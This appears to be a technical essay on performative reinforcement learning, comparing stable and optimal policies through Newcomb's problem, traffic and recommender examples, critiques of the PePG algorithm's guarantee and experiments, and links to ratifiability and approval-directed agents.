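Basu and colleagues claim that their algorithm, PePG, converges to performatively optimal policies, but their theorem only bounds the gap between its best policy and the optimum by ε + O(1/(1 − γ)). More iterations reduce ε but not the second term.

With rewards between −R and R, no two policies can differ in value by more than 2R/(1 − γ). The proof in the appendix gives the constant for the fixed error:

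√2 R/(1 − γ) × (1 + 2γψ/(1 − γ))

where ψ is the largest feature value in the transition model. At γ = 0.9 and R = 1, values lie between −10 and 10, and this error is at least 14.1. A policy that earned nothing at any step would satisfy the guarantee, since it is at most 10 below the optimum. Once ψ exceeds 0.023, the error is larger than 20 and every policy satisfies it.

The theorem also covers a class of environments that does not fit the definition of M(π), because the rewards depend on the policy's parameters and not on the policy itself. The policy has one parameter θ for each state and action. It gives the action a probability proportional to exp(θ), and the reward for that action is ξθ, clipped to [−R, R]. If ξ is positive, adding the same number to all the parameters in a state can raise the rewards there without changing the policy. Once every parameter is at least R/ξ, every reward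 is R, whatever the agent does.

A more general version in the appendix allows other reactions. Its fixed error is proportional to the environment's sensitivity but also grows with 1/(1 − γ)². For Newcomb's problem with γ = 0, this error is at least 30, although the best and worst policies differ by only 5. Basu and colleagues present their factor of 1/(1 − γ) as an improvement on the higher powers in the bounds for retraining. But Mandal and colleagues' bound goes to zero as the environment becomes less responsive, whereas the constant above stays at 14.1 or more.

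The gradient can still point toward a better policy when the guarantee is uninformative, as it does in Newcomb's problem. The evidence for the algorithm therefore has to come mainly from its experiments.

### The grid-world comparison

Basu and colleagues used an 8 × 8 version of Mandal and colleagues' grid world, with one follower. They set γ = 0.9, collected 100 trajectories per iteration, and ran each algorithm for 1,000 iterations with 20 random seeds.

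| Algorithm | Approximate final value | Typical change between successive occupancy measures |
|---|---|---|
| PePG without an entropy bonus | 18 | 0.01 |
| PePG with an entropy bonus, λ = 2 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Mixed delayed retraining | 5 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| Repeated retraining | Near 0 | Below 10⁻¹⁴ |

Retraining nearly converged, but at a low value, while PePG's policy kept changing and earned more, as one would expect if the stable policy were poor. The delayed method was somewhat disadvantaged because Rank and colleagues designed it for environments that adjust gradually, and this one responded immediately.

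The values themselves are hard to explain. Basu and colleagues list only penalties, at least 0.01 for every cell and 0.02 for the goal, so with γ = 0.9 no policy can have a value above −0.1. Reaching the goal may have earned 1, as in the original experiments of Mandal and colleagues, but even an agent that earned 1 at every step would have a value of only 10. An entropy bonus could account for the 11, but not for the 18 that PePG reached without one. An undiscounted total or a different reward scale might explain these numbers, though the paper mentions neither.

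It is also unclear what information the algorithm used about the follower's reaction. The paper derives the reaction terms for its own class of softmax environments, but the follower responds to estimated action values on an altered copy of the grid, and the paper does not explain how the derived terms describe this behavior. The ranking may well be right, but the size of the advantage means little until someone reproduces the experiment with a clear reward scale.

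Shorter runs of 100 iterations suggest how much the settings matter. With an entropy bonus, runs with λ = 2 finished at about 0.05, while runs with smaller values finished between −0.01 and 0. Among five learning rates, the largest, 0.5, reached the highest value, about 4, but its results varied most between seeds.

PePG deploys one policy per iteration, or 1,000 in its main experiment, while Chen and Huang's experiment used 802,000 evaluations. The two experiments used different environments, but most of the difference comes from the method. PePG replaces trial deployments with a model of how the environment reacts to the policy, so an error in that model can lead it to update the policy in the wrong direction.

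### Giving every policy a value

The most direct approach is to estimate the value of each policy instead of each action. Albert and Heiner in 2001 and Oesterheld in 2018 considered learning in Newcomb's problem along these lines, before performative reinforcement learning was named. A learner could try one-boxing probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, record the average reward of each, and keep the best. It would not need to know why one policy earned more than another, or whether its environment contained a predictor.

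The number of policies soon makes it impossible to try them all. An 8 × 8 grid with four directions has 4⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁸, deterministic policies. The best policy may not be among them, because an optimal policy can be random, as in Death in Damascus. If each state allows 11 possible probabilities for choosing between two actions, ten states give about 26 billion policies.

Policy evaluation networks, which Harb et al. proposed in 2020, could reduce the number of trials. These networks take a description of a policy and predict its return, so data about one policy also informs the estimates for similar ones. The learner can then improve the policy by following the gradient of the predicted return. If the training data contains returns measured after the environment has reacted, the predictions will include the effect of that reaction. They will be least reliable for policies unlike any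 the learner has deployed, and an unexpected reaction to those policies could do the most harm.

### Agents that learn through an auction

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a learner that uses only the rewards it receives. The theory assigns no reward to options the agent did not take. It is designed for agents with limited computing power, which cannot work out every consequence of what they know and may face environments that contain descriptions of them.

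One of their examples offers a choice between a guaranteed payment of 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the guaranteed payment, and 0 otherwise. The second option looks twice as good while the agent takes the guaranteed payment, but pays nothing if the agent switches to it. An agent that could always work out its own choice in advance and pick the better option would therefore contradict itself.

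The proposed learner, a boundedly rational inductive agent, considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. The agent's reward estimates must not exceed the rewards it receives, on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent's estimate, the agent must also keep testing it, and may reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

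An auction can implement these conditions. Each hypothesis has wealth that limits its bid. In each round, the agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks over time but sums to infinity, so none is excluded forever.

Suppose one hypothesis recommends taking one box and promises 10, while another recommends taking both and promises 12. When the first wins, it pays 10 and gets 10 back. The second needs slightly more than 10 in wealth to outbid the first, but gets back only 5 because the predictor has foreseen the choice, so it must accumulate wealth again before its next win. If these are the only two hypotheses, the paper's sample allowance lets the second win at about rounds 8, 32 and 123. Each gap is roughly four times as long as the last, so the share of rounds with two-boxing goes to zero.

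Oesterheld and colleagues derive this behaviour from a general theorem. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that always yields at least a certain reward when chosen, its long-run average reward will be at least that high. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking one box guarantees a reward of 10.

The comparison with Q-learning depends on whether the predictor can predict the agent's experiments. An ε-greedy Q-learner experiments at random times, so when it experiments by taking both boxes, the opaque box is usually full and it earns 15. The auction uses a deterministic rule to choose when to test, so a predictor that knows the program can predict a test of taking both boxes. The opaque box is then empty, and the agent earns 5. Such an agent's policy in each round is simply its action, so its value estimate for the action already includes the effect of the prediction.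 If the predictor failed to predict the tests, the agent would have the same problem as the Q-learner.

A deterministic agent is vulnerable in Death in Damascus because Death can foresee every choice. The theory nevertheless does not require agents to randomise, because minimising regret, the usual standard for learners in adversarial settings, can require an agent to minimise its rewards. In Newcomb's problem, for example, taking both boxes is the only policy with no regret about the action, and it earns the least. The agent's options can still include a coin toss. If Death knows that the agent will toss a coin but cannot predict the result, this option earns 5 on average. Another theorem then guarantees the agent at least 5 in the long run, provided the results are unpredictable by the agent's own standards.

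The guarantees hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to behave well. The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, and it tries to maximise only the current reward. In an environment with several states, one could treat a whole episode as a single round and offer complete policies as options, but the number of options would then grow as quickly as before.

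### Planning for the worst predictor

Aryal and colleagues' agent also evaluates whole policies. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making for agents that cannot assume any of their models of the world is correct. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some models without probabilities and judge a policy by its lowest value across those models, whereas a Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every model and averages the policy's value over them.

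In the researchers' program, each model consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. The value of a policy with return f is the minimum of λE_μ[f] + b over all models in the set. When an observation rules out some histories, the offset includes the value those histories would have had, which keeps later decisions consistent with the agent's original plan.

Solving Newcomb's problem did not require the worst-case rule. The payoffs and the predictor's accuracy were known, so the set contained only one model and the minimum was that model's expected value. A Bayesian planner would have made the same choices if it had searched the same list of policies and let the forecast depend on the policy. The result therefore supports evaluating whole policies, but not the worst-case rule in particular.

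That rule would matter if the accuracy were unknown. Suppose the agent faces the payoffs of Bell and colleagues and knows only that the accuracy lies between 0.6 and 0.95. Always taking one box then earns 6 points per round at the lowest accuracy and 9.5 at the highest, while always taking both earns 9 at the lowest and 5.5 at the highest. If the agent takes one box half the time, the predictor forecasts each choice half the time whatever its accuracy, and the agent earns 7.5. A planner that maximizes its worst-case earnings would choose this mix, and would give up 2 points per round if the predictor turned out to be 95% accurate.

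Aryal and colleagues measured a similar loss in an experiment where the agent had to learn but the environment did not respond to its policy. The agent chose between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7. In risky worlds, the better arm occasionally gave a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, the same as a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A greedy Bayesian agent that considered risky worlds only 1% likely had a median regret of 609.6. When 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did worse, with a median regret of 39.6 compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

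## Whether stability or optimality is the right target

Anyone who deploys a policy into a responsive environment has to decide whether to look for a stable policy or an optimal one. The papers behind the two frameworks use different targets, mostly because they differ on what a learner can achieve.

Mandal and colleagues describe repeated retraining as a common strategy and focus on it because they take their solution concepts from performative prediction. They also mention that in stochastic games where a leader commits to a policy and a follower replies, computing the best commitment is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the problem grows. This suggests that optimal policies may be hard to find, but the followers in those games choose best replies, which can change abruptly, while the theorems of Mandal and colleagues assume a gradual response. Stable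 points can be hard to compute too, as the PPAD result for performative prediction shows. Mandal later calls stability the "natural fixed-point solution concept". Retraining does stop at a stable point, but this doesn't show whether the return there is high or low.

Chen and Huang call the optimal policy the "ultimate goal" and treat the stable one as an approximation that earlier researchers accepted because they could not attain the optimum. They often call stable policies suboptimal, but this is not always true, since one policy can be both stable and optimal, as in Death in Damascus. Bell and colleagues define the best policy by its expected return alone. They study ratifiable policies because standard value-based learners cannot converge to anything else, and they leave open whether rationality also requires ratifiability.

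None of these papers argues that a stable policy is better than one with a higher return. Even Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced both concepts for prediction, hold that a model must be judged by its loss on the data that results from deploying it, the standard that defines optimality. The case for stability must therefore rest on its practical advantages or on the philosophical arguments for ratifiability.

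### What a stable policy offers

Once the environment has settled in response to a stable policy, no other policy would do better in that environment. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) points out that a model at a stable point has the practical benefit of needing no retraining to cope with the changes it causes.

But in both frameworks the environment settles under any policy that stays the same. Traffic is as constant around a fleet that always presses on as around one that always gives way, though an analyst would conclude from the data that only the first fleet should change its driving. Even with a stable policy, the company would still have to retrain from time to time, because traffic also changes for other reasons, such as new roads.

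*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls a predictor stable if the data it induces cannot refute its optimality. Stability is less reassuring when that data could not have revealed a better option. For instance, data from cars that always give way could never show that pressing on would be better. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) calls this "self-validating lock-in" and gives the example of a navigation system that looks good because its operators judge it on traffic it has shaped. Miller and colleagues describe stability in such settings as "a vacuous guarantee of performance".

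A better argument for stability is that the operator need not know how strongly the environment responds. In the version of Newcomb's problem where a full opaque box holds c, always taking both boxes, the stable policy, earns 5 whatever c is, and always taking one earns c. A designer who chooses one box because they believe c is 10 loses 2 points per round if c is 3. But choosing both boxes loses 5 points per round if c is 10. If 3 and 10 are equally likely, one-boxing averages 6.5, so uncertainty about the response does not by itself favour the stable policy. Miller and colleagues treat the stable policy's insensitivity to the response as a defect. In one of their examples, the stable point is the same for every strength of response, and they call it "oblivious to the performative effects".

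### Ratifiability as a rule of rational choice

Philosophers have defended a condition much like stability for reasons unrelated to retraining. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines it precisely. Let U(A | B) be the expected utility of act A, calculated with the beliefs the agent would have on learning that it will do B. Act B is ratifiable if U(B | B) ≥ U(A | B) for every alternative A. As before, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem.

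If we replace acts with policies, ratifiability becomes stability, and U(π | σ) becomes V^π_σ, the value of following π in the environment that σ produces. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by U(B | B), which becomes the performative value. Skyrms mentions that Walliser had already connected this kind of maximisation with Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits first. The choice between stable and optimal policies therefore closely matches the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists.

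Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to repair his evidential decision theory, which recommended taking one box in Newcomb's problem, an answer he had come to regard as a mistake. Requiring the choice to be ratifiable changed the recommendation to taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jeffrey later conceded that the repair does not produce the causal answer in every case. It also reports James Joyce's objection that the motivation for ratifiability depends on causal relations, so the repaired theory is no longer purely evidential.

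Suppose the act an agent chooses was ratifiable for some stretch of time right up to the choice, and the agent's beliefs about the world given each act changed continuously. Skyrms proves that no other act then has a higher expected utility at the moment of choice. Pursuing a ratifiable act therefore can't lead the agent astray, judged by its beliefs at that moment. But an agent that expects the opaque box to be empty and takes both boxes also meets this standard, so the theorem is little help to someone who can still influence what the box will contain.

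He also shows that if an agent knows it will maximise causal expected utility and knows how it will break ties, it must already be certain that it will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is certain before it starts deliberating that it will take both boxes. A predictor who knows as much about the agent as the agent knows about itself can predict this and leave the opaque box empty.

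Ratifiability also has trouble as a general rule when no act is ratifiable or when several are. Skyrms's Mean Demon problem resembles Death in Damascus, but one act loses 50, the other loses 100, and the agent can't randomise. Neither act is ratifiable, and Skyrms suggests that an agent who sees this may as well ignore ratifiability. Continuous NDPs avoid this problem by letting the agent randomise. Skyrms's Nice Demon problem has the payoffs of the Coordination Game, so both acts are ratifiable and the rule allows the agent to settle for a payoff of 1.

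The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett to compare degrees of ratifiability. With two options, A and B, the degree of B is U(B | B) − U(A | B), the amount the agent would lose by switching from B to A. The degrees in the Nice Demon problem are 1 and 2, so the proposal selects the better act. In Newcomb's problem, they are −5 for taking one box and 5 for taking both, since taking both always earns 5 more.

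However, switching away from an option can lose more even when that option earns less. Suppose *b* always earns 3, while *a* earns 4 when the predictor expects *a* and 0 when it expects *b*. The degrees are then 1 for *a* and 3 for *b*, so the proposal favours *b*, although always choosing *a* would earn 4 and always choosing *b* would earn 3.

### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

People who favour taking one box point out that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. The article also describes a way to reconcile the two sides. Someone who expects to face the problem can rationally cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the predictor will detect it and fill the opaque box. Causal decision theorists can accept this and still hold that taking only one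 box is irrational once the boxes are in place.

A company that deploys a policy is in much the same position as someone cultivating a disposition. The deployment causes other drivers to change their expectations, so even under causal decision theory the company should count that effect and choose pressing on, worth 100, over giving way, worth 50. The causal argument for taking both boxes applies only to a single act when the expectations are already fixed.

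Evidential decision theory does not always favour the optimal policy either. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows the beliefs and desires behind a choice learns nothing further about the prediction from the choice itself. This argument holds exactly when the predictor reads the policy. If the agent knows that it takes one box half the time, it knows that the opaque box is full half the time, whichever action the random draw selects. Taking both boxes then earns 5 more on average, so evidential reasoning about the action recommends taking both. Evidential reasoning about the policy recommends always taking one box. In these environments, it therefore matters more whether the agent evaluates actions or policies than whether it reasons causally or evidentially.

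Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, notes that a few authors think a proper decision theory should select policies. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually already do this, because the value of an action depends on how the agent will handle the situations that follow. He also cites arguments that both causal and evidential decision theory recommend that an agent modify itself to follow a slightly different theory. A designer convinced by the case for two-boxing might therefore still build a machine that takes one box.

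### Who moves after whom

The case for the optimal policy assumes that the environment responds to the policy soon enough to matter. Suppose a fleet known for pressing on starts to give way, and other drivers need n junctions to notice. The fleet earns 15 at each of those junctions and 5 at every later one, so with γ = 0.9 the switch is worth 150 − 100 × 0.9ⁿ. This exceeds the 100 from continuing to press on if n is at least 7. If a fleet known for giving way starts pressing on, it earns nothing until drivers notice and 10 per junction from then on, which is worth 100 × 0.9ⁿ. This exceeds the 50 from continuing to give way only if n is at most 6.

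If drivers take at least seven junctions to notice, giving way is the better policy for both fleets, even though the calculation includes the drivers' whole reaction. The performative value does not reflect this because it assumes that the environment has already adjusted. But a discount factor of 0.9 per junction discounts the future very steeply. With γ = 0.999, the assertive fleet gains from switching only if drivers take at least 693 junctions to notice. A company that expects to run its cars for years should probably use a discount factor at least that high, which makes the performative value a reasonable guide.

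Stability is the appropriate target when nobody can observe the policy, because committing to it then achieves nothing. For example, two companies that design their cars at the same time, without knowing each other's plans, can only choose designs that are good responses to what they expect the other to do.

In a single round of Newcomb's problem, the agent and its designer have different interests because they choose at different times. The agent chooses after the boxes are filled, so it gains 5 by taking both. But the designer chooses the program before the predictor reads it, and a program that takes one box earns more.

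### Keeping to a policy that looks inferior

Suppose the company deploys the optimal policy, under which its cars press on. Its analysts will still calculate that giving way in this traffic would be worth 150 instead of 100. A trial with a few cars on random days will confirm this, because the trial doesn't change what other drivers expect. Anyone at the company who wants to keep the optimal policy will then have to argue against a successful trial.

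If the company gives in, its cars do well until drivers notice, then go back to earning 5 points per junction. If drivers expect it to give in, they may never start keeping their distance, so the company may never get the 100. In effect, drivers are responding to the company's whole practice, including its habit of retraining. Economists call this kind of problem time inconsistency.

The strongest practical argument for stability seems to be that a company may be unable to commit to the optimal policy. The argument rests on a distinction between direct and indirect control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia uses to defend causal decision theory. An agent directly controls an option if it can adopt it at will. It usually controls a sequence of choices only indirectly, by making each choice when its time comes, and the rationality of each choice is then evaluated separately. A company that ships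 software it cannot later change directly controls the whole sequence, while one that decides every week whether to retrain directly controls only this week's decision. Unless the second company can bind itself, the optimal policy may not be available to it, and a stable policy may be the best it can maintain.

The company can make its commitment easier to keep by changing what it accepts as evidence. Data from the assertive fleet alone makes giving way look better, but a record of what happened after earlier policy changes may not. If the company once switched expecting 150 and got 50, it has good reason to distrust the next such forecast. It could also adopt a new style only after testing it long enough for traffic to react, although such tests are slow. Bell and colleagues hope for learners that detect and correct their own failures in these environments. One sign of failure would be a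 return that repeatedly falls short of the forecast after a policy change.

Banning all retraining would be a poor solution, because traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the cars. The company has to distinguish those changes from the ones it causes, and data from a single policy may not be enough for that. Committing to the optimal policy is easy only when that policy is also stable.

### Steering people

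A policy can earn more by suiting people better or by changing them to suit it. *Performative Power* (2022) calls these effects learning and steering. It splits a firm's loss after deployment into the loss on the population as it was and the change in that loss as the population responds. A firm that minimises the total does at least as well as one that only fits existing data, because it can steer people towards more predictable behaviour, which need not benefit them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering with power in digital markets and describe performative power as a measure of how far a platform can steer participants through its predictions.

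Suppose a recommender earns one point for each click. Users with broad tastes click on 60% of recommendations from a varied selection and 50% from a single genre. If the system shows them only that genre for months, they lose interest in the rest. They then click on 80% of recommendations from the genre and 40% from a varied selection. The optimal policy is to show only that genre, so an algorithm that maximises performative value would narrow users' tastes to get more clicks.

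Stability does not rule out this outcome. Once tastes have narrowed, the single genre is the best response to them, so it is a stable policy, just as the varied selection is for users with broad tastes. A company that starts with varied recommendations will keep them when it retrains, but if it starts with one genre, perhaps because it had little else to offer, retraining will keep users' tastes narrow. Although the result for users can be the same, the objection to steering is stronger against optimality, because a learner that seeks the optimum searches for profitable ways to change people, while retraining changes them only by accident.

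A system that predicts people accurately may still be influencing them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* finds that a predictor can actively shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

Some steering is welcome. A bank that takes into account how high interest rates cause defaults might charge less, so more of its borrowers could repay. The assertive fleet is more troubling because it gains by making other drivers wait, and its 100 points don't include their delay. Much of the objection to steering is therefore an objection to the reward. If the recommender's reward fell when users lost interests they valued, the optimal policy might keep their tastes broad. But such a reward would be hard to define, because users whose tastes have narrowed may sincerely say they are satisfied. As long as the reward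 only counts clicks, a company has good reason not to pursue gains that come from changing what people like.

### How the reward is computed

How a designer computes the reward can also determine what an agent chooses. Oesterheld studies approval-directed agents, which try to maximise the score an overseer gives their chosen action. The overseer estimates how much the designer would value the outcome. The agent and the overseer may each reason causally or evidentially, and Oesterheld asks whose reasoning determines the action when they differ.

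Suppose first that, in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the overseer sees the payoff and uses it as the score. The overseer's decision theory then makes no difference. An evidential agent expects 9 from taking one box and 6 from taking both, so it takes one. A causal agent assigns the same probability x to the opaque box being full whichever choice it makes. It expects 10x from one box and 5 + 10x from both, so it takes both.

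Now suppose the overseer sees only the action and has to estimate the payoff. An evidential overseer scores taking one box at 9 and taking both at 6, so either kind of agent takes one. A causal overseer scores taking one box at 10x and taking both at 5 + 10x, so either kind of agent takes both.

| Basis of the score | Overseer's reasoning | Causal agent takes | Evidential agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
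| Observed payoff | Causal or evidential | Both boxes | One box |
| Action alone | Evidential | One box | One box |
| Action alone | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |

This puts a causal overseer in what Oesterheld calls a peculiar situation. After the agent has taken both boxes, the overseer agrees that the opaque box is probably empty and that 6 is the most accurate estimate of the payoff. But the overseer can't both give accurate scores and get the behaviour it wants, because accurate scores will teach the agent that taking one box scores higher, and the agent will then make what the overseer considers the wrong choice.

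Designers who want the overseer's judgement to determine what the agent does should therefore have the overseer assign the reward before seeing the results. Oesterheld warns that this makes the reward less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer considers both the action and the results, designers need to align its decision theory with the agent's. His analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, so it does not show how an agent would acquire that model.

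In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends on the observed outcome, so the agent's own way of choosing determines what it does. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that reads the policy, a value-based learner that keeps exploring can then converge only to taking both boxes. Rewarding the action alone could change this without a new algorithm. If an overseer gave the car 10 points for pressing on and 5 for giving way at every junction, whatever the traffic did, an ordinary Q-learner would learn to press on. To set these scores, the overseer would first need to know how traffic reacts to each style of driving.

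Fixed scores for actions would not work in Death in Damascus, because they would either favour one city or leave the learner indifferent, and neither would give it a reason to choose each city with equal probability. The overseer would have to score the whole policy. For the recommender, an overseer that scores recommendations before seeing any clicks could leave out the gains from narrowing users' tastes, provided it can foresee which recommendations would narrow them.
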